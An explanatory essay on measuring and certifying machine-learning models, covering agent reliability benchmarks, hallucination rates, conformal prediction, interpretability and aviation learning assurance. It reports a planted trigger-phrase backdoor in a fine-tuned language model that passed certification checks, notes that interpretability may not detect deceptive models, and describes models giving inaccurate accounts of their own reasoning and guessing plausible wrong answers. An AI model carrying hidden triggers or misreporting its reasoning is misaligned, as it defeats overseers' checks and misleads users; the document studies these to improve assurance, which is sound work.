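A doctor couldn't use the confidence of the model that always states 70 percent to decide which answers to check, even though that model is perfectly calibrated. With the poorly calibrated model that states 90 or 40 percent, the doctor would catch every error by checking all the answers below 50 percent. Engineers can also fix that model's calibration afterwards by replacing each stated number with the accuracy they observed at that number. This doesn't fix poor discrimination, because answers that had the same confidence before the conversion still have the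 same confidence after it. Discrimination therefore seems more valuable for safety than calibration, but it has improved less.

Very high confidence is hard to check. Under the zero-failure rule, testers need about 30,000 answers given with 99.99 percent confidence, all of them correct, to confirm that the model is right that often.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, reads files and reasons over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions, with the temperature set to zero where the company allowed it. The researchers then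 repeated the tasks with various disturbances.

They calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Quality | What the metrics measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether success, the types of action, their order, and the cost are the same from run to run | Success and cost vary a lot, and the order of actions varies more than their types |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy | Most models cope with faults and formats, but many are sensitive to rewording |
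| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | Calibration has improved, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how severe the violations are | Recent models break rules much less often |

An overall reliability score, which averages the first three qualities, rose only slightly over the 24 months of model releases, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. They left safety out of the score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1 percent.

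Bigger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers attribute this to more capable models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more between runs. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

To test robustness, the researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 percent, using seven kinds of fault, such as timeouts and truncated data. They also reordered fields and changed date formats. Most models did nearly as well as before. But some did noticeably worse when a language model rewrote the instructions in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. The latest models generally did modestly better with these rewritten instructions.

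These robustness metrics divide accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy, which can hide changes on individual tasks. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks both before and after a rewording, it gets a perfect score, even if 20 tasks that used to succeed now fail and the 20 that used to fail now succeed. The tests also use only changes that somebody might make innocently, so they don't measure robustness to deliberate attacks, and nobody has proved a limit on the effect of other rewordings.

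On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations, such as disclosing customers' data, were rare in the newest models.

Correcting the benchmark also made nearly all agents look more predictable on the 26 checked tasks than on the full 50, because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is confident and correct. Consistency didn't reliably improve, as expected, since an agent that gives the same correct answer every time is consistent even if the key marks it wrong.

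The researchers admit several limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each benchmark was tried with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and another might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. Beyond these admitted limits, 26 tasks is a small number, since each task is worth almost four percentage points.

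They also distinguish their scores from reliability in the traditional sense, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. There is no agreement on what counts as a failure for an agent, what demands it will face or what its operating conditions are. An authority could therefore use these scores to compare two agents, but not to calculate failures per hour.

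On harder tasks, it would be unwise to count on greater accuracy to make models more consistent. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, models became considerably more accurate without becoming much more consistent. The researchers accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but consider this irrelevant to current models. The results of Kelly and colleagues give some support to the idea that consistency improves with accuracy, because the best models on easy questions also had much smaller gaps between their best and worst performance.

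### Models that guess

A model can give warning by declining to answer instead of stating a number. Pan and colleagues argue that when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person, engineers should count this as a success. Most tests don't count it as one. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses more than declining to answer. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is roughly the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The name is a bit misleading, because a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of all answers are false.

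Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported hallucination rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger overall than GPT-6 Astra, but it guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86 percent on an earlier version of the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

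Combining these rates with accuracy makes them easier to interpret. The table shows approximately what each model would do with 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version of the test) | 57 | 37 | 6 |

Carbon and GPT-5.5 have almost the same accuracy, but when they give an answer, Carbon is right about 93 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for GPT-5.5. The two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is much too large for that to matter much. Carbon guesses wrongly more often than Argon but gets ten more answers right, so which of them is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

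A model can also decline too often. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes answerable questions with others that a model should decline. The small model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36 percent of the answerable ones. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did better, declining 94 percent of the questions it should have and only 3.6 percent of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B declined just 11 percent of the questions it should have. A reviewer needs both rates, because a model that always declined would score perfectly on the questions it should decline.

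Models seem to be worst calibrated on very difficult questions. An encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level academic questions, reproduces results from February 2026. The three most accurate models listed had calibration errors of 46 to 50 percent, while some older ones had errors near 80 percent. Much more accurate models have appeared since. Some of the error may come from the test itself, because an outside investigation suggested that around 30 percent of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

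### A list of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses any model's confidence to produce a list of possible answers instead of just one. It guarantees that the list contains the right answer in, say, 90 percent of cases, a percentage called the coverage.

Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin into ten conditions and gives each condition a probability. Engineers take 1,000 photographs with known diagnoses that they didn't use in training. For each photograph, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct condition, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the 1,000 scores and take the 901st smallest, which in this example is 0.85. For each new patient, the system then lists every condition with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15 percent.

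The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 1,000, the score for the new patient's true condition is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when all the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. The list includes the true condition if that score is no higher than the 901st smallest of the original scores. The chance of that is 901/1,001, or just over 90 percent.

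This argument holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities are uncalibrated. A bad model produces longer lists. The length of the list is therefore a useful warning, because a doctor who sees six possible conditions knows that the model hasn't narrowed the diagnosis much.

But the 90 percent is an average over all patients. Suppose a tenth of patients have darker skin, the model is much worse for them, and 99 of the 1,000 photographs show such patients. If their scores are all above 0.9 and everyone else's are at most 0.85, the 901st smallest score is the highest score among the other 901 patients. The lists will then include the true condition for practically every patient with lighter skin and for none of the patients with darker skin. Overall coverage is still about 90 percent:

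0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%

The patients left out may not even get a warning. If the model is confidently wrong about them, their lists will be short.

Engineers can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each group. With 100 photographs of patients with darker skin, they would use the 91st smallest score as the threshold. That guarantees 90 percent coverage within the group, but someone has to know that the group matters and be able to recognise its members. Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every possible patient individually and still give useful answers when the inputs vary continuously.

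The guarantee also averages over the choice of the 1,000 photographs. With one particular set, the true coverage is typically between 88 and 92 percent. If the clinic later buys a new camera, new patients' photographs no longer come from the same source and the guarantee doesn't hold.

Stricter guarantees need far more data. To promise that at most one list in a million omits the right answer, engineers need at least 999,999 labelled cases. With fewer, the list has to include every possible answer. Conformal prediction is therefore much better suited to a clinic where a doctor chooses from the list than to a system that has to meet an aviation target.

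### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

These guarantees fail when inputs change, so engineers often add an out-of-distribution detector to catch unfamiliar inputs. The simplest kind flags any input on which the model's confidence is low. Others use the network's internal values to measure how far an input is from the training examples, or use a separately trained model to estimate how probable the input is.

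Low confidence is an unreliable warning of failure, because a model can be most confident on inputs unlike any in its training data. For example, a simple model with one input, *x*, might give the probability of a disease as 1/(1 + e^(10 − 2*x*)). If its training data covered values of *x* from 3 to 7, its highest output within that range is 98 percent, at *x* = 7. If a nurse then types 50 instead of 5.0, the output is 100 percent to more than 30 decimal places, although 50 is far outside the training data and the correct input would give 50 percent. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (Hein and colleagues, 2019) proved that ReLU networks generally have this problem when an input is far enough from the training data.

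Estimating how probable an input is can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on, probably because the house-number pictures are smooth and simple, which makes their pixels easier to predict.

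A detector of unfamiliar inputs may pass its tests and still raise too many false alarms. Suppose it flags 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 10,000 inputs, it will correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 500, so roughly 98 percent of its alarms will be false. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop paying attention to the detector.

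A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs won't necessarily catch the model's errors. A model may handle images from a new camera well and still miss a collapsed lung in an ordinary-looking X-ray. These detectors are useful for spotting broken cameras and gross changes in conditions, but engineers need to test how many of the model's actual errors they catch.

### Can people tell where a model will fail?

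People usually decide whether to trust a model with a task by judging how hard the task is. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues examined whether this works. They tested several generations of language models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, and asked people how difficult the questions were and whether the models' answers were right.

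Models made more errors on questions that people found harder, so human judgement was of some use in predicting errors. But the researchers found that at every level of difficulty, even the lowest, models made some errors that people didn't spot, so people couldn't safely rely on the answers. Older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas newer ones gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking them often accepted.

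The models in that study are now several generations old. Newer models make far fewer errors on easy questions, though the more recent results on coffee mugs suggest that they still make some. The low guessing rates of the Gemini 4 models show that developers can reverse the trend towards plausible wrong answers, although not all have done so.

Engineers who study a model's errors can predict where it will fail better than ordinary users can, at least by kind of task. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests leading models on interactive puzzles set in three-dimensional scenes. The models clicked and dragged accurately, but 57.1 percent of their failures came from misreading the picture, and misjudged depth was the most common cause for every model. Seeing the result of an action often didn't help, because the models misread that too. Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of its 375 attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed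 97, and perception errors accounted for 39 of the 56 extra failures. An engineer could therefore predict that such models would struggle to judge which of two boxes is nearer, but would find it much harder to predict which particular pictures they would fail on.

### Models that forecast other models' failures

An assessor is a model that predicts in advance whether another model will succeed at a particular task. The simplest way to build one is to train it on the other model's results on past tasks. An assessor trained this way may learn accidental features of those tasks and do badly on new ones, as the pneumonia detectors did.

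*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, a 2025 paper whose first author is also Lexin Zhou, tries to avoid this by describing tasks in more general terms. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning, attention or specialist knowledge it demands. The researchers compared the ratings for questions from 63 tasks with the results of 15 language models to see how each model's chance of success falls as each demand rises.

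This gives a reason for each forecast. Suppose a model nearly always succeeds on questions that need reasoning up to level 3 and nearly always fails at level 5, but succeeds at every level of knowledge. It will then probably fail a question that needs level 5 reasoning and little knowledge, even if the question comes from an untested subject. An assessor that used the 18 ratings predicted success on individual questions better than assessors that learned directly from the text, especially for new kinds of task. The scales are less useful for predicting failures caused by something they don't describe, such as a typo in the instructions.

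Other researchers test the forecasts themselves. *PredictaBoard*, a 2025 benchmark, scores language models in pairs with assessors that predict their failures. It measures how many questions a pair must reject to keep errors among the rest below a chosen limit. A less accurate model can rank higher if its failures are easier to foresee, which is sensible for safety-related work.

Suppose a model fails 10 of every 100 tasks, and an assessor rejects 20 tasks, including 8 of the 10 failures. The model then fails 2 of the remaining 80, or 2.5 percent. That is a quarter of the original error rate, but people have to do the fifth of the work that the assessor rejects. To reduce the error rate to one in a million while still accepting 80 of every 100 tasks, the assessor would have to miss only about one failure in 125,000. Engineers would have to measure this miss rate with the same kind of random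 test as before, and repeat the measurement whenever the model or the assessor changed.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A model may give no dangerous answers in a test of 1,000 requests but still give some when it handles a billion, so counting failures in the test can't predict them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurred.

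A language model picks words partly at random, so each request has some probability of producing a given bad output, even if that output never appears. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability. Engineers can calculate it for a specific piece of text from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. They can estimate it for a broader kind of behaviour by repeating the request many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs.

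Most requests have a negligible elicitation probability, and the danger comes from the few with the highest. The researchers found that the highest probability in a sample grows in a regular way as the sample gets larger. If *p* is that highest probability, −log(−log *p*) tends to rise by the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 4.5 for 10,000 requests, about 3.4 for 100,000 and about 2.5 for a million. The worst of a million requests would then produce the bad output about once in 340 attempts, although a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly not have produced it.

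Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples and found that the forecasts could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as were used to make them. That is more evidence than Levy and Perl offer for the extreme end of their bell curve. But the forecasts still depend on the pattern continuing beyond the range anyone has checked, and on the requests in use resembling those in the test. Like Levy and Perl's curve, they can miss a rare phrase that makes the model behave completely differently.

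The method also depends on a model's randomness. For a frozen image detector, the probability of missing an aircraft in a given picture is either 0 or 1, so its successes don't show how close it came to failing. Engineers could use the detector's confidence as a substitute, but an image in which it confidently misses an aircraft would then rank among the safest in the test.

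## Whether measurement can stand in for understanding

Engineers can estimate a model's accuracy, test its robustness and forecast some of its rare failures without knowing how it works. If those measurements are good enough, an authority could perhaps approve a model that nobody understands. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Assurance needs evidence about how a system behaves, and does not need knowledge of the mechanism behind the behaviour.
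2. People can measure the relevant behaviour without interpreting the model's parameters.
3. The measurements remain true when the system is in use.
4. The measured levels are good enough for the hazard.

Developers have to make this argument separately for each system. All four premises might be true of a model that sorts scans for doctors, while the last is false of a similar model that controls a car's brakes. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the claim that nobody needs to know the mechanism.

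### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London defended that claim in 2019 with examples of drugs that doctors prescribed on the evidence that patients got better. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

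London also points out that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because the accepted theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected beta-carotene to protect against lung cancer, but in a large trial, people who took it had more lung cancer and more deaths. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work. London concludes that authorities should restrict a model to the tasks it has been tested on, and should not prefer a less accurate model just because it is easier to explain.

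This is a good argument against accepting an explanation in place of a trial. But a trial of a model may reveal less than a trial of a drug. The results of drug trials apply to new patients because human bodies are alike in most of the ways that matter, and because a drug's effect usually changes gradually with the dose. A model's output can change completely between two images that look the same to people.

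Drug regulators also know where to look for harm. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and regulators then demanded better tests for harm to the foetus. Engineers have only begun to list what can make models fail, such as unfamiliar cameras and differences between hospitals.

Finally, patients accept more risk than airline passengers do. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. That may be acceptable when the untreated illness is worse than the side effect, but the same failure rate would be far too high for an aircraft.

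### People are opaque too

Examiners license pilots after watching them fly and asking them questions, without inspecting their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. For example, a loan officer might approve an applicant because of a good first impression, then sincerely give the applicant's income as the reason. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand those decisions.

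In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill does not dispute that people are opaque, but argues that what matters is whether the hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so they differ within fairly narrow limits, whereas developers train models on very different data, give them different goals and replace them quickly. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms, but only in certain kinds of situation.

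The pilot's licence illustrates Hill's point. A flight test lasts a few hours, but the examiner can infer much more than the test covers. They know from long experience of people that somebody who lands well in a crosswind will also recognise a runway with snow or a deer on it. The same kind of inference fails for models. Anyone who had watched KataGo beat strong players would have wrongly assumed that it could defend a ring of stones, as human amateurs can.

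Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. If a model can't recognise a snowy runway, every aircraft that relies on it is in danger on the same snowy day. The same weakness in one pilot in a thousand would endanger few flights that day, and most of those would have a second pilot who could recognise the runway.

Hill's argument is a reason to demand more evidence about models than about people, but that evidence doesn't have to come from transparency. Hill accepts that there might be no relevant difference between opaque AI and humans if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and people had observed it for a long time and found it as predictable as humans. An authority could try to come close to those conditions by freezing a model, restricting its use and testing it for much longer than any person is tested. Waymo's 271 million miles are far more driving than any examiner sees before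 licensing a driver, although each update makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current system.

### Reliable processes

In *Grounds for trust* (2018), the philosophers Durán and Formanek propose a general theory of when people can trust computations they can't follow. They call it computational reliabilism and apply it to computer simulations. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody could check every step. They give four grounds for calling a simulation reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

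A newly trained model has no history of use, and experts can't use their knowledge of the subject to check rules they can't read. A weather simulation, by contrast, contains equations that physicists already accept.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs "most of the time". An aircraft detector could meet that definition while missing two aircraft in five. An authority would have to add a required rate of true outputs and the conditions in which it applies.

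Durán also argues that high accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán objects that a person's face doesn't justify anyone in believing that the person is a criminal, however well the network sorts the photographs.

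One problem is that the labels recorded whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted, not who had committed crimes. The two groups of photographs may also have differed in some incidental way, as the X-rays from different hospitals did, and the test with random labels couldn't rule that out. To judge reliability, Durán would also consider scientific practice and the views of other experts. Reliabilism therefore supports the claim that nobody needs to read a model's parameters, but it doesn't justify relying on scores alone.

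Worden rejects even the more modest claim, arguing that engineers test a device mainly to confirm a theory of it, which they then use to predict the cases they didn't test. For example, the safety case for a steam locomotive can ignore streets and beaches because locomotives stay on rails. Worden thinks there is no such theory for neural networks, so passing a test case shows only that the network passes that case.

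This is too strong, because testing a model on a random sample from the conditions of use puts a bound on its error rate without any theory of the model. Worden's objection works better against claims about particular inputs or new conditions, which random sampling doesn't cover. Worden also accepts that using a network may be beneficial if it diagnoses patients better than doctors do in the same circumstances, and people would have to measure its performance to establish that it does.

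### Using models that people can read

Developers could avoid much of this dispute by using models that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do this for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque models. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

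Simple models also give users fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries independently, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Reading a model can reveal problems that an accuracy test would miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The prediction would therefore have scored well in a test on other patients from the same hospitals, but patients could have died if a doctor had used it to decide whom to send home.

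London replies that the network's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, and that people should test a model on the decision they plan to make. That is right, but somebody has to suspect the problem before designing the test. A doctor who saw "asthma lowers the risk" in a readable model would suspect it immediately.

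Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent, and the researchers gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite another comparison as strong evidence against the trade-off. They also tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at classification, so developers may have to try several.

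More recent opaque models have made the trade-off harder to dismiss. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public leaderboard that compares models on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91 percent of datasets. The table uses ratings from November 2026, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. CatBoost combines many decision trees. The last column shows how much a model's error would fall, on average, if it matched the best result on each dataset.

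| Model | Readable? | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 17% | 35% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | – | 21% |
| CatBoost, tuned | No | 1,389 | 72% | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 99% | 4% |

The expected wins exaggerate the differences, because a model wins even if its error is only slightly lower. The EBM is close to CatBoost on the last measure, which fits Rudin's claim about the opaque models of 2018. But the gap between the EBM and the best models is now substantial. If the EBM's error on a typical task were 10 percent, the best result would be about 8 percent.

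Developers are also improving readable models. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that makes predictions from features people can interpret. The network matched all the standard opaque models on two datasets and was slightly worse than two of them on another. These comparisons did not include the models now at the top of the leaderboard.

The leaderboard covers only data in tables. Rudin thinks developers can make image models readable in some respects without losing accuracy, but "readable" is much harder to define for pixels. A detector could look for wings and a tail and then apply a simple rule, but it would still need an opaque network to find the wings. For data in tables, an authority could reasonably ask developers, before they use an opaque model, to show how much accuracy a readable one would lose. For perception, there may be no fully readable model to compare with the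 opaque one.

### What explanations can add

Rudin argues against explaining opaque models on the grounds that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent. This is a good objection to simplified copies of a whole model, but a more limited statement can be exactly true, such as a proof that a network's answer stays the same when its input varies within a stated range.

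A common way to explain an image model's output is a heatmap (or saliency map), which highlights the pixels that seem to have influenced the output most. If the heatmap for an aircraft detector highlights the aircraft's wings instead of its vapour trail, an engineer may take this as evidence that the detector has learned the right features.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting near the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change. Heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

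The researchers also trained networks on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps of a handwritten zero, although the network did no better than guessing. Only two methods fully passed both checks. One likely reason the others failed is that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned. In an example from Rudin, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

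*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2022) showed that the results of the weight-randomisation check depend on the data, so researchers shouldn't compare heatmap methods by this check alone. Passing the check shows only that a heatmap depends on the network's weights. The heatmap could still misrepresent how the network uses the pixels it highlights.

Interpretability researchers try to identify the mechanism that produces a model's outputs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right. The researchers said their method gave satisfying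 insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's activity into readable features, after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive models, though it could usefully add to other safeguards.

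Explanations are much better evidence when engineers test them. If a heatmap suggests that a detector relies on vapour trails, engineers can erase the trails from test images and count how many more aircraft it misses. Even an unreliable explanation method can suggest useful tests, as long as nobody treats a reassuring heatmap as proof of safety.

### Two models with identical test results

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that authorities need evidence from inside a model. They define a prediction-side certificate as any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of the inputs X, the correct answers Y and the model's outputs f(X) during certification. This includes accuracy, calibration and the coverage of conformal prediction. They define explanation fidelity as how closely a model's sensitivity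 to each input matches a trusted reference.

Their theorem takes any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½. It states that there are two models, f and f′, a certification distribution P and a deployment distribution P′ such that:

- every prediction-side certificate is the same for f and f′
- the explanation fidelity is 1 for f and at most 1 − β for f′
- f′ is less accurate than f in deployment by at least γ.

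The proof uses an input that is always zero during certification. For example, suppose two models warn the crew when their score is above zero:

f: *x* − 5

f′: *x* − 5 + 100*v*

Here *x* is a sensor reading between 0 and 10, and *v* comes from a second sensor that switches from 0 to 1 only in icing. If nobody tests the models in icing, *v* is always 0 and their outputs are identical. In icing, f′ gives a warning whatever *x* is. In the researchers' own numerical example, accuracy in deployment fell from 82 to 41 percent, although all the certificates were the same. They also show that the result holds approximately when the hidden input varies slightly during certification.

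Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of fault requires access to the model's structure. The theorem doesn't quite establish that, because it assumes that all the evidence comes from inputs drawn from P, and so it shows the limits of testing under expected conditions. A tester who couldn't see the parameters could still set *v* to 1 and see the score rise by 100. Access to the parameters helps because a reviewer can notice the weight of 100 without guessing which input to try.

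Measuring sensitivity can also miss the fault. If the extra term were 100 × max(0, *v* − 0.5), a small change in *v* would have no effect when *v* is 0, so the two models would have the same outputs and sensitivities on every certification input.

In an experiment with a similar result, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on data containing a planted trigger phrase. The attack then succeeded almost every time, while coverage on clean data stayed between 88 and 90 percent. They acknowledge that checking the model's explanations on clean inputs didn't reveal the trigger either.

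Their measure of explanation drift worked better on a simpler model, which predicted whether Telegram messages would be widely forwarded. As they planted more examples of a misleading cue, the measure rose from 0.10 to 0.18 and tracked the attack's success. But the model would still have passed, because elsewhere in the paper they set the acceptable limit at 0.20.

### Scores that become targets

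People can measure a model's accuracy, consistency and calibration from its outputs alone. Proving robustness requires the model's parameters, but a program can process them without anyone understanding them. The premise that people can measure the relevant behaviour is therefore plausible for any quality somebody has defined. It is less plausible when developers are trying to raise a particular score, or when nobody has thought to measure an important quality.

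Suppose an authority requires a detector to find 99 percent of aircraft. A developer's model finds 95 percent and raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000. The developer might reach 99 percent by lowering the score at which the model reports an aircraft, but false alarms might then rise to one image in 50. At ten images a second, that is one every five seconds, and the crew would soon ignore the alarms. The authority could add a limit on false alarms, but the developer might then meet both limits by giving warnings later.

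Durán similarly notes that developers can "manufacture" high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. In the Telegram experiment, as the attack's success increased from 28 to 88 percent, the model's accuracy on validation data rose from 73 to 89 percent, because the planted cue made the task easier. Anyone watching only the accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

Regulators have met this problem in ordinary engineering. Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Exhaust measurements exposed the fraud only when researchers took them on real journeys, which the software didn't recognise as tests.

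A machine-learning model can cheat on a test without anyone intending it to, because training favours whatever lowers the measured error. For the pneumonia detectors, recognising the hospital was an effective way to lower it. Authorities can reduce the problem by keeping test cases secret, having a separate team choose them and setting limits on several qualities at once, but these measures don't help with a quality that nobody has thought of. Reading a model is one of the few ways to discover such a quality before the model enters service, as the asthma example suggests.

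### From the test to the hazard

Measurements often stop being accurate once a model is in use. The pneumonia detectors and Epic's sepsis model both performed worse at other hospitals than their developers reported. Conditions can also change over time in a single setting. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a version of their Telegram model on messages from January 2026 and used conformal prediction to aim for 90 percent coverage. Actual coverage fell from 93 percent in January to 82 percent by May. An authority would therefore need to keep checking the measurements after approving a model and restrict its use to conditions where they still hold.

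How accurate, robust and predictable a model must be depends on the hazard, and no feasible test can show that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. For hand-written software, authorities rely instead on requirements, reviews and traceability, which all depend on people understanding the code. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could claim higher reliability than their tests show if they already had strong reasons for confidence, and understanding a model's design could provide such reasons.

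## How measured qualities are used to approve a system

Authorities can use requirements and reviews as evidence for most of a system, and measurements for the part that developers train. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, has developed such a scheme, which it calls learning assurance.

In its *Concept Paper* of March 2024, EASA defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. This extends the development assurance of hand-written software to trained models. EASA wrote the paper to prepare for later rules. It isn't law, but EASA can already refer to it in individual certification projects.

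### From the operating domain to the test set

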